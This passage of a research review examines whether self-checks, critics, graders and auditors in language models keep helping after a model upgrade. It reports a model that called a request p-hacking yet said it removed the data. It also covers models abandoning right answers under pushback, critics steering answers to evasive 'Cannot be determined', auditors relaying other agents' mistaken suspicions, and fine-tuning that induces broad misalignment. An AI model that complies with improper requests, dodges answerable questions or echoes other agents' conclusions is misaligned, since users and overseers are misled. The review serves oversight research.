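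| Rewarded only for accuracy | 13.9% | 61.7% |
| SCoRe | 12.2% | 64.9% |
| Rewarded for revising, with no objection | 15.0% | 60.7% |
| Hears an objection, but only the first answer earns a reward | 14.0% | 61.8% |
| Must rule on the objection, but the ruling earns nothing | 2.9% | 70.5% |
| Full method | 1.0% | 73.5% |

The large improvement came only when training presented the model with an objection and rewarded the answer it gave afterwards. Objections alone weren't enough, nor was a reward for revising alone. Rewarding the ruling added a smaller improvement.

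The content of the objection also mattered. On nine other benchmarks, the full method raised Qwen's final accuracy from 50.0% to 55.9% when each version was given its own objections. With objections unrelated to the answer, the gain was 2.7 points instead of 5.9. Using a larger Qwen model to write the objections brought no further gain. SCoRe also helped here, reaching 53.2%, although it didn't reduce surrender. Asking the untrained Qwen to review its answer left its accuracy at 50.1%.

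Four more models received the same training. Before it, Gemma 3 12B gave up right answers on 20.2% of the questions, IBM's Granite 3.1 8B on 14.7%, Llama 3.1 8B on 6.6% and Qwen3 14B on 1.8%. Afterwards, the figures ranged only from 0.8% to 2.6%. A change in the last stage of training can therefore largely remove a difference between model families that looks like a fixed trait. The models argued with themselves, so part of the original spread may reflect how persuasive each model's objections were.

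These experiments use actual counterarguments, which give a model more information than "Are you sure?" or an instruction to find problems. They also cover only questions with answers that a program can check. They show that training can remove a tendency to give in, but not that existing models give in because they lacked this training.

### Why commercial models can't settle the question

Developers rarely publish full details of how they train their models, so comparing commercial families can't isolate any of these causes. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar baselines but diverged when asked "Are you sure?" They could differ in their pretraining text, example conversations, instructions to judges and reinforcement learning problems. Testing more commercial models wouldn't show which of these differences is responsible.

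Models with the same family name can also have been trained by different companies. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which judged its own answers poorly in Phalod's test, is a Llama base model that DeepSeek trained further. Tsui compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base. On grade-school maths, the blind spot was 13.4% for DeepSeek's model and 97.1% for Meta's. Pretraining can't explain that gap, but the companies' later training differed in many ways besides the number of visible corrections, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause.

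An open model such as Olmo 3 would allow a better test, because its developers published versions saved between training stages. Researchers could give each version the same right and wrong answers to revise, with the same prompt and enough room to reply. If the corruption rate jumped after preference training, for example, they could repeat that stage with choices made by different judges and see whether the jump disappeared. That result would identify a cause for Olmo, but whether it applied to GPT or Claude would depend on training details that only their developers know.

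## Do self-checks for safety and honesty reverse as well?

Self-checks for safety and honesty can help on one task and harm on another, but there is no good evidence yet that the same check makes one model safer or more honest and another less so. The closest result comes from turning on a model's reasoning, which isn't a self-check.

Safety and honesty are harder to score than arithmetic because a model can fail in two ways. It can go along with something harmful or dishonest, or it can refuse or hedge when the request was fine. A prompt to be more careful may reduce the first kind of failure and increase the second. If a test contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, and the test can't show whether the self-check made good answers worse.

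### Moral self-correction

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), most of them at Anthropic, introduced the idea that language models can make their answers less biased when asked to, in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They gave RLHF-trained models of up to 175 billion parameters questions that invite stereotyping or discrimination. In one condition, they added a request to make sure the answer was unbiased, and in another they also had the model reason about how to avoid bias before it answered. The requests began to work at about 22 billion parameters and generally worked better with larger models and more RLHF.

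A stronger effect wasn't always better. In one test, the model decided whether to admit law students to a class, and only the student's race varied. The largest model discriminated against Black students by about 3% without the request, and in their favour by about 7% with the request and the reasoning.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) later found an effect in a smaller model. In *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, they repeatedly told a 7-billion-parameter model to avoid bias or toxic language. Its answers to questions about social bias improved in the first round and then leveled off. When it rewrote toxic text, the toxicity kept falling for about six rounds.

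The first-round instruction, like Ganguli and colleagues' requests, came with the question, before the model had answered. So the improvement on bias came from a better first answer, and the later rounds, which were true self-checks, added nothing. The toxicity result is better evidence for self-checking, but it comes from a single model, so we can't tell from it whether other models would respond the same way.

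### A critic inside the reply

Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, compared six models on a true critique-and-revise check. Each model drafted an answer as a helpful assistant, then took the role of a critic and wrote the final answer, all in one reply. They tested four versions of the critic, one simple and three with instructions drawn from ethics, law or psychology.

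The two benchmarks were TruthfulQA and BBQ, which tests for social bias. Each BBQ question comes with a short passage and three options, one of which is "Cannot be determined". Only some passages contain the answer. The table shows the results for the psychological critic, which told models to look for overconfidence and biased thinking.

| Model | BBQ: baseline accuracy | BBQ: fixed | BBQ: spoiled | BBQ: change in points | TruthfulQA: fixed | TruthfulQA: spoiled | TruthfulQA: change in points |
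|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 90.0% | 59 | 126 | −6.1 | 75 | 25 | +6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.3% | 28 | 71 | −3.9 | 32 | 4 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.2% | 15 | 21 | −0.5 | 32 | 18 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.0% | 20 | 19 | +0.1 | 18 | 3 | +1.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.8% | 38 | 33 | +0.5 | 45 | 8 | +4.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.0% | 46 | 36 | +0.9 | 20 | 4 | +2.0 |

The same critic made Gemma 27B and DeepSeek worse on BBQ and better on TruthfulQA, and none of these four changes is plausibly due to chance. The effect therefore differed between tasks rather than reversing between models. On BBQ, the two losses are well established, but none of the gains is.

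The other critics don't produce a clear reversal either. With the ethical critic, Maverick fixed 40 BBQ answers and spoiled 9, a significant gain. Gemma 27B fixed 41 and spoiled 50, a loss that could easily be due to chance. The critic evidently affected the two models differently, but it may not have harmed Gemma.

Corruption rates differ more clearly between models. Maverick and Gemma 27B had the same baseline accuracy with the psychological critic, but Gemma changed 126 right answers to wrong ones, while Maverick changed only 36. As with maths and exam questions, some models abandon right answers far more often than others.

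The critic could do harm because its revisions tended to change answers to "Cannot be determined". That was the new answer for 122 of the 126 right answers that Gemma spoiled and 58 of the 59 wrong answers that it fixed. In one example, a passage describes two neighbours, an unemployed person with low vision and an engineer at a technology company who wears glasses. A model correctly chose the engineer when asked which of them works as a developer. Its critic then changed the answer to "Cannot be determined" on the grounds that not all engineers are developers.

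A push towards that option helps when the passage lacks the answer and harms when the passage contains it, so the same critic could have raised Gemma's score on a different mix of passages. A company that tested the check only on ambiguous cases would see the model become safer but miss the errors the check causes when the passage contains the answer.

Li-Chen and colleagues also gave the models 480 harmful requests. With every critic, every model complied less often in its final answers than in its drafts. The drop ranged from 2 to 64 percentage points and was largest for DeepSeek with the ethical critic, where compliance fell from 73.1% to 9.1%.

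That fall probably overstates the benefit. DeepSeek's drafts, written before either critic had responded, complied with 73.1% of requests when the prompt described an ethical critic but only 31.7% when it described a simple one. Telling DeepSeek that a critic would follow may have made its drafts less careful. A fair comparison would use its answers when the prompt doesn't mention a critic. Every request was harmful, so the test didn't measure whether the critics also made the models refuse reasonable requests.

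### Does reasoning improve research integrity?

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did include reasonable requests in *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists*. They wrote 18 scenarios in which a colleague asks an AI research assistant to do something improper, such as dropping inconvenient data. Each has a nearly identical version in which the request is legitimate, for example because the laboratory had recorded that the data were contaminated. They tested the models on each scenario with no pressure and with four kinds of pressure from colleagues or the institution.

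Nine models answered with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning significantly improved Qwen 3.5 Flash 9B, significantly worsened GPT 5.4 Mini, and made no significant difference to the other seven. This tests the effect of reasoning before answering, not of being asked to review an answer, but it is still relevant because a model can examine its conduct while it reasons.

Qwen got 77 questions right only with reasoning and 26 right only without it. GPT 5.4 Mini got 48 right only with reasoning and 162 right only without it. The table shows the results by question type.

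| Type of question | Number | GPT 5.4 Mini: reasoning off | On | Qwen 3.5 Flash 9B: reasoning off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the type of misconduct, if any | 180 | 50.6% | 60.0% | 51.1% | 65.6% |
| Choose the right course in related situations | 540 | 67.8% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| Make decisions about the research data | 1,080 | 83.0% | 71.0% | 82.3% | 85.4% |

Reasoning made GPT 5.4 Mini better at naming misconduct and worse at deciding what to do with the data. The significance test counts every question equally, so its result depends mostly on the data decisions. The study's main integrity score weights the three question types equally, and GPT 5.4 Mini's score barely changed (67.5 to 67.3). Whether reasoning harmed the model therefore depends on how much each type of question should count.

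The significance tests also treat the 1,800 questions as independent, although they are 360 questions asked under five conditions. If every change had occurred in all five, there would be only a fifth as much independent evidence. GPT 5.4 Mini's loss would still be significant. Qwen's gain would be borderline before correcting for nine comparisons and not significant after, so the harm is better established than the benefit.

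### A safety instruction that depended on the language

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports that a safety instruction appeared to help in English and harm in Japanese, an effect called "alignment backfire". The instruction told models to refuse harmful or coercive demands and protect vulnerable people. It came at the start and didn't ask the models to review anything they had written, so it wasn't a self-check either.

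In each simulation, ten copies of Llama 3.3 70B played residents of a facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive. Fukui scored the conversations with an index that rose with sexual content and private thoughts (written in brackets or between asterisks) and fell with protective language. The index was 1.84 standard deviations lower in English and 0.77 higher in Japanese when all ten residents had the instruction than when none did. The Japanese result is uncertain (95% interval 0.06 to 1.92), and Fukui hadn't predicted it.

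It's also unclear whether the Japanese conversations got worse. The instruction increased protective language in them too, and refusals rose from 52% to 74% when the authority figure ordered the residents to be silent. In a larger experiment with 16 languages, the index rose in eight and fell in eight. But the two groups of languages differed significantly only in the amount of bracketed private thought, and more of it isn't obviously more harmful.

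Fukui then tested GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. In Japanese, the index didn't change significantly for either model, so the apparent harm was specific to Llama. But a reversal would require a model to improve, and neither clearly did. The instruction also didn't reliably increase protective language in either model, so it may not have worked on them as intended.

### Models fine-tuned into broad misbehaviour

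Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether strengthening such a model's identity would help. The main method was further training rather than a prompt. The model saw two summaries of a news article and learned to pick the one it had written.

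In one experiment, GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art. Training it to recognise its own writing then cut its average misalignment score from 0.49 to below 0.1, close to the original model's 0.03. But training on general knowledge or on correct medical or financial advice worked about as well, so the improvement may have had little to do with identity.

Identity training worked less well on a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code. When the researchers asked this version "Who are you?" 100 times, it gave mostly consistent, correct answers, whereas the version with unusual tastes gave many different ones. Tagade and colleagues propose that identity training helps only when the earlier fine-tuning has disrupted the model's identity. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only two training sets and one model.

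The order of the training mattered too. Training on correct financial or medical advice was the best remedy for a Qwen model that had already learned from risky financial advice. But when the model learned the correct advice first, the risky advice made it more misaligned than it would have been without the correct advice.

During fine-tuning, the software automatically adds an identity prompt telling Qwen2.5-32B that it is Qwen. When Tagade and colleagues removed this prompt, all three sets of bad examples unexpectedly caused less misalignment. The researchers suggest that a clear identity gives the harmful training something to disrupt.

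*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that reported rates of emergent misalignment depend on a small set of questions, the choice of AI judge and the cut-offs for calling an answer misaligned. Tagade and colleagues used those questions for one of their four measures. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that apparently rapid recoveries largely disappeared after controlling for response length. Response length could matter here because the correct answer in the identity training was always a single digit, which may have taught the model to write shorter replies.

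### Judging an act and being governed by the judgement

A check on conduct can work only if the model's judgement affects what it does. In one of Tripathi and colleagues' scenarios, a lead researcher asks for the removal of three data points that weaken a result but have no recorded problems. DeepSeek V3.2 called the request "p-hacking", which means manipulating an analysis to get a significant result, and chose refusing to change the data as the most defensible course. But when asked in a separate prompt what it had done with the points, it answered that it had removed them.

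This is one case, and the model chose among written options rather than editing a real dataset. But the wider results also suggest a weak link between how a model judges a request and what it decides to do. Across all the models, 79.4% of decisions about the data were right when the model had labelled the request correctly, compared with 85.7% when it had labelled the request wrongly.

Wrong labels didn't improve the decisions. Models mislabelled legitimate requests more often than improper ones, and legitimate requests also had easier data questions. Those two differences alone would produce rates of 78.6% and 83.7%, close to the actual figures, even if labels and decisions were unrelated within each group. But the labelling question had 19 options, so a model could recognise misconduct and still give it the wrong label, as DeepSeek did.

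A gap like DeepSeek's has at least three possible explanations. The model may not consider whether an action is proper while it is working on a task. It may consider this but give more weight to finishing the task. Or its judgement may be only what it has learned to say when someone asks about ethics. A prompt to assess each action first could help in the first case, but might do little in the other two. Tripathi and colleagues put each question in a separate prompt, so their results don't show whether DeepSeek would have decided differently if asked to judge the request just beforehand.

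*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) found that a prompt to reflect on safety can change the behaviour of unsafe models by very different amounts, depending on the kind of training that made them unsafe. The difference was clear in a Qwen model but slight in a Llama model.

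## What can oversight assume when a self-check moves to a new model?

When answers are easy to verify, a self-check that helped one model will probably help the next, though perhaps by a very different amount. On other tasks, whether it helps or harms needs to be measured again. A self-check that helped one model can also harm a more accurate successor, even if both revise in the same way. If each model corrects 50% of its wrong answers and changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones, revising would raise accuracy from 60% to 74% for the first model but lower it from 90% to 86% for its successor.

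### What each oversight practice relies on

Some human reviewers read a model's critique before they judge an output, such as a long program that would take them hours to check without help. This works with a new model only if its critiques still lead reviewers to better decisions than they would make on their own. If the critiques make their decisions worse, reviewers reject good work because of plausible but invented flaws, or trust bad work because the critique reports no problems.

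An old instruction can cause the second problem. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that this model may take a phrase like "be conservative" literally and report fewer bugs. A team might have added that phrase because an older model raised too many false alarms. Anthropic recommends asking for every finding and filtering the list in a separate step.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses critique and revision to produce training data. A model answers a harmful request, criticises the answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. For this to work, the rewrites must be better than the drafts on average. If the 90% model in the example above wrote the drafts, revision would leave developers with a training set of 86% good answers instead of 90%.

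A harmful revision in ordinary use affects one reply, but in training data it becomes an example to imitate. The harm is greater if the wrong answers share a pattern. In Li-Chen and colleagues' bias test, nearly all the right answers that Gemma 3 27B changed to wrong ones became "Cannot be determined". Training on those revisions could teach a model to dodge questions it can answer.

An automated grader's rates of accepting good and bad outputs must carry over to the new model. Suppose 80 of 100 outputs are good, and a grader accepts 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. It passes 80 outputs, of which four are bad. If a new grader still accepts 95% of the good ones but 60% of the bad ones, it passes 88, of which 12 are bad, and the higher pass rate could look like progress.

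A grader's reliability can also depend on the order of the answers. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose the best of four answers by Llama 3.2 to each of 200 maths problems. After Reitich shuffled the answers, Qwen still chose whichever came first 67.5% of the time. Its corruption rate, measured against the answer that originally came first, rose from 1.7% to 8.4%. Overall, Qwen chose a correct answer on five fewer problems, a drop small enough that it could be chance.

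Teams also write safety instructions for one model and keep them for its successor. Such an instruction must still prevent bad replies without spoiling good ones. If it spoils more good replies on the new model, that model may refuse reasonable requests or leave out information users need, while the team still counts the instruction as a safeguard.

### Can measured rates predict new results?

A model's measured correction and corruption rates can closely predict its accuracy on similar problems. Reitich tested this with arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity. A model solved each problem, then solved it again after seeing another model's worked solution. Reitich estimated both rates from two batches of problems and used them to predict accuracy on a third.

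When Mistral received Llama 3.2's solutions, the predictions were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. Reitich then reweighted the third batch as if every problem came from a single level, and the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level cut the error to 3.8 points. The original predictions looked accurate partly because errors at different levels cancelled out.

People tend to give a more capable model harder work, so an upgrade can change the mix of problems as well as the model. Either change may make rates measured before the upgrade wrong for the new model.

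Reitich doesn't claim that rates carry over to another model, and the experiment gives a good reason not to assume they do. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it saw Llama's solutions, but Llama's fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when it saw Mistral's. Each model saw the other's work, and Mistral's was much worse, so this doesn't show a self-check reversing. But someone who had tested the procedure only on Mistral would have expected a large gain on Llama too.

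### Auditors that relay instead of checking

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested whether a model that audits other models checks their conclusions or just repeats them. Six AI agents each handled one step of a simulated supply chain, and Arslan planted a defect, such as a missing record, at one step. Each agent reported what it had seen and, if it raised an alarm, named the step it suspected. A different model then read the reports and had to name the step where the defect entered.

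With GPT-4.1 mini as the agents and a Qwen3 model as the auditor, the auditor's accuracy depended heavily on whether any agent had suspected the right step. When none had, the auditor found that step only 4.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% when it was given the original documents for the same cases. Deleting only the line that named a suspect, and keeping the observations, raised its accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2%.

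The auditor depended just as much on the agents when there was no defect. In 7,996 such cases where every agent stayed silent, it never accused anyone. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with GPT agents and 62.6% with Claude agents.

Arslan repeated the deletion with three more auditors. The table shows how many points each auditor gained when the agents' suspicions were wrong.

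| Auditor | GPT-4.1 mini agents | Claude Haiku 4.5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | +41.2 | +26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +38.3 | +25.9 |
| GPT-5 | +23.1 | +8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +39.0 | +30.5 |

All eight gains are statistically significant, so wrong suspicions misled every auditor. A stronger auditor wasn't necessarily more independent. GPT-5 reached 28.1% on the GPT agents' cases after the deletion, well below the much smaller Qwen model.

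The losses from deleting the line varied more. When an agent had suspected the right step, the deletion removed useful information, and the Qwen auditor lost 14.7 points with GPT agents and 9.0 with Claude agents. GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 lost between 1.5 and 30.0 points, and only two of their four losses were significant. In a second setting, where the agents built and tested software, the Qwen auditor gained even more from the deletion and had no clear loss.

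Whether to delete the line depends on how often the agents are wrong, much as the value of revision depends on baseline accuracy. With GPT agents, the deletion gained the Qwen auditor 41.2 points when the agents were wrong and lost it 14.7 when they were right, so it breaks even when they are wrong 26% of the time (14.7/(41.2 + 14.7)). GPT-5 gained less from the deletion. The two stronger auditors lost 17.5 and 30.0 points when these agents were right, and even the smaller loss would put GPT-5's break-even point at 43%. If the agents were wrong 35% of the time, the deletion would help the Qwen auditor and harm GPT-5. The GPT-5 estimates come from about 200 cases each, so this example illustrates a possible reversal but does not establish one.

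### One instruction, several models

Two experiments gave the same instructions to models from several developers. Both are relevant to whether a prompt that works on one model will work on others, though neither tested a pure self-check.

In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models make forecasts about research, such as which of four papers would collect the most citations. The models worked as agents that could search local files and run code. Ye and colleagues then added a prompt with instructions to work offline, restate the goal, plan the steps and run the smallest useful command when checking their work. Claude models tended to improve, GPT models often stayed level or got slightly worse, and Gemini models varied.

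This is weak evidence of a reversal, because the comparison is a scatter plot without significance tests and little of the prompt concerns checking. It still suggests that a team shouldn't adopt a general "careful work" prompt for GPT models just because it helped Claude.

In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues posed as twelve different people and asked six models how to quit smoking. They then repeated the questions with a prompt listing facts that every user should get. Without the prompt, all six models named prescription medicines to teenagers much less often than to adults. The prompt narrowed that gap in every model.

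The self-check prompt increased the amount of information in one model's replies and reduced it in the other's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from including an average of 3.7 of seven key facts to 5.1, while Grok 4.3 went from 6.1 to 5.5. These figures exclude a question about pregnancy, where the advice is different. Most of Grok's drop was intended, since the prompt ruled out unproven methods and Grok almost stopped mentioning quitting "cold turkey". But Grok's replies also became half as long, and the share that mentioned health risks fell from 83% to 63%, although the prompt required them to be included.

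A team that measured only the gap between teenagers and adults would conclude that the prompt had carried over perfectly. Yousefi and colleagues point out that even that gap is an imperfect target, because official US guidance doesn't recommend these medicines for minors.

### What developers advise

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* generally advises developers to have Claude verify its answer before finishing, which the company says "catches errors reliably, especially for coding and math." For Claude Opus 5, however, it advises deleting instructions such as "double-check your answer", along with any separate verification steps built for older models.

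According to Anthropic, Opus 5 already checks its work, so extra instructions to do so use more tokens without improving the result. If so, the old self-check would be redundant rather than harmful. Anthropic gives no accuracy figures, however, so the self-check could still slightly help or hurt on particular tasks.

The advice does not always call for fewer instructions on newer models. For developers who need to keep Claude Sonnet 5 on a low effort setting for speed, Anthropic suggests adding an instruction to think carefully. OpenAI tells developers who build coding agents on GPT-5.5 to specify which tests they expect and what counts as finished. But Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding tool for more advanced models. That figure covers all kinds of instructions,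 not just checks.

Anthropic publishes several versions of a safety instruction about children's medicine doses and tells developers to use the one for their model, exactly as written. It also advises them to retest any technique whose description names a specific model before using it on another.

### The case for assuming some transfer

Some evidence suggests that most checks keep working on new models, which would make retesting everything wasteful. All five models in Stav and colleagues' experiment improved on the easily checked satisfiability problems. All seven of Arimbur's models improved when they saw the error messages from their failed programs. Safety instructions can carry over too. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from its chat service than with no standing instructions.

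Retesting to detect a loss of two points can also take more than a thousand questions with known answers, and many organisations don't have that many for their own work. If they dropped every check they couldn't retest, they would lose some that help.

It is therefore reasonable to keep a check provisionally when a mechanical procedure can confirm the answer and an undetected mistake would do little harm. But the check may help the new model much less than it helped the old one. On the satisfiability problems, the gain from the same check was ten times as large for Mistral Large as for Gemini Pro. A team that had planned its staffing around the larger gain would have too few people after moving to Gemini Pro.

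This argument doesn't extend to moral judgements, open-ended advice or questions of fact that a model can't work out. Overseers also need the most help in these cases, because people can't easily check the answers either.

### Which remedies work?

The most direct remedy is to measure the correction and corruption rates on each new model. On a strong model, the corruption rate is easier to measure than the correction rate because most of the model's initial answers are right. With 1,000 questions and 95% baseline accuracy, only 50 answers are wrong. If the check fixes 10 of them, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Adding questions that the model is likely to get wrong narrows that range, but its errors on those questions may not resemble its ordinary errors.

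Measured rates can prevent large losses. When Llama 3.2 received Mistral's poor solutions, Reitich used the rates from two batches to decide whether to apply the procedure to the third. The rates predicted a loss at every level of complexity, so the procedure was never applied, and accuracy averaged 84.9% instead of the 64.9% it would have averaged with the procedure.

Another option is to apply a check only where baseline accuracy is low. This follows from the break-even formula if the two rates stay the same, but they may not. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose between two of Llama's answers to each of 1,319 maths problems, and grouped the problems by number of sentences. This raised accuracy in the three groups with five sentences or fewer. In the group with six or more, where Llama's baseline was lowest, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 51.5%. That is a net loss of only three answers, and Reitich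 picked this grouping after trying six features, so the drop may be noise. Still, problems that are hard to solve can also be hard to judge, so low accuracy isn't enough reason to apply a check.

Outside feedback is a third remedy. Anthropic recommends giving Claude a check it can run, such as a test that passes or fails.

But a model also has to use the feedback well. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check, such as an exact word count. After each draft, the program listed all remaining violations, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

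Better first drafts don't explain all of that range. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts by Qwen3 14B to reach an exact length, Llama succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen only 15.8%. In 85% of the failed attempts at the length tasks, the model repeated one of its earlier drafts word for word.

Instruction tuning affected how models used the feedback, and not always in the same way. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B tended to leave the length unchanged when told to cut words. After tuning, Llama came much closer to the requested cuts. Qwen made fewer edits that increased the error, but it also left the length unchanged more often. So a feedback system tested on one model can fail to improve another's output, even when the feedback is perfect. The two strongest models succeeded at least 99% of the time, so this risk matters most for teams that move to a smaller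 or cheaper model.

Extra material from another model is not always reliable feedback. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when it saw only its own program and 100 when it also saw material written by Mistral. Running the tests first and leaving the passing programs alone would have prevented all of these failures.

Models gain most from judging other families' answers, so a checker from another family is a good choice in principle. But Arslan's Qwen auditor came from a different family from both sets of agents and still repeated their mistakes. A separate checker should see the original material before it sees anyone's conclusion. A replacement checker also needs its own test, as GPT-5's results show.

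### An acceptance test for an upgrade

The following test combines these remedies and should run before a new model replaces the old one.

1. Collect recent cases with known answers, in roughly the proportions that the system meets in use. Include cases where the right response is to leave a good answer alone or to help with a reasonable request.
2. Keep the wording of the check, the layout of the messages, the length limit and the scoring rule the same as in real use. Have the new model answer every case, then run the check.
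3. Run a control in which the model simply answers again, to see whether the check adds anything.
4. Count the answers that the check fixed, the answers that it spoiled and the replies that the scoring program couldn't read. Do this separately for easy and hard cases. If the real system repeats the check, repeat it here too.
5. For a grader, give the old and new versions the same good and bad outputs, including some that the new model wrote. Compare how often each version accepts the good ones and the bad ones. If people make the final decision, measure their accuracy with and without the critiques.
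6. Keep the check if the results show a gain that justifies its cost. Otherwise, turn it off or collect more cases. Don't use the revised answers as training data until the revisions have beaten the drafts.

Suppose a new model gets 940 of 1,000 cases right, and the self-check corrects 18 of the model's 60 errors but changes 28 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.3. The check probably isn't worth an extra message on every case, because a gain of 0.3 points is about the most the team could hope for, although the result doesn't prove that the check does harm.
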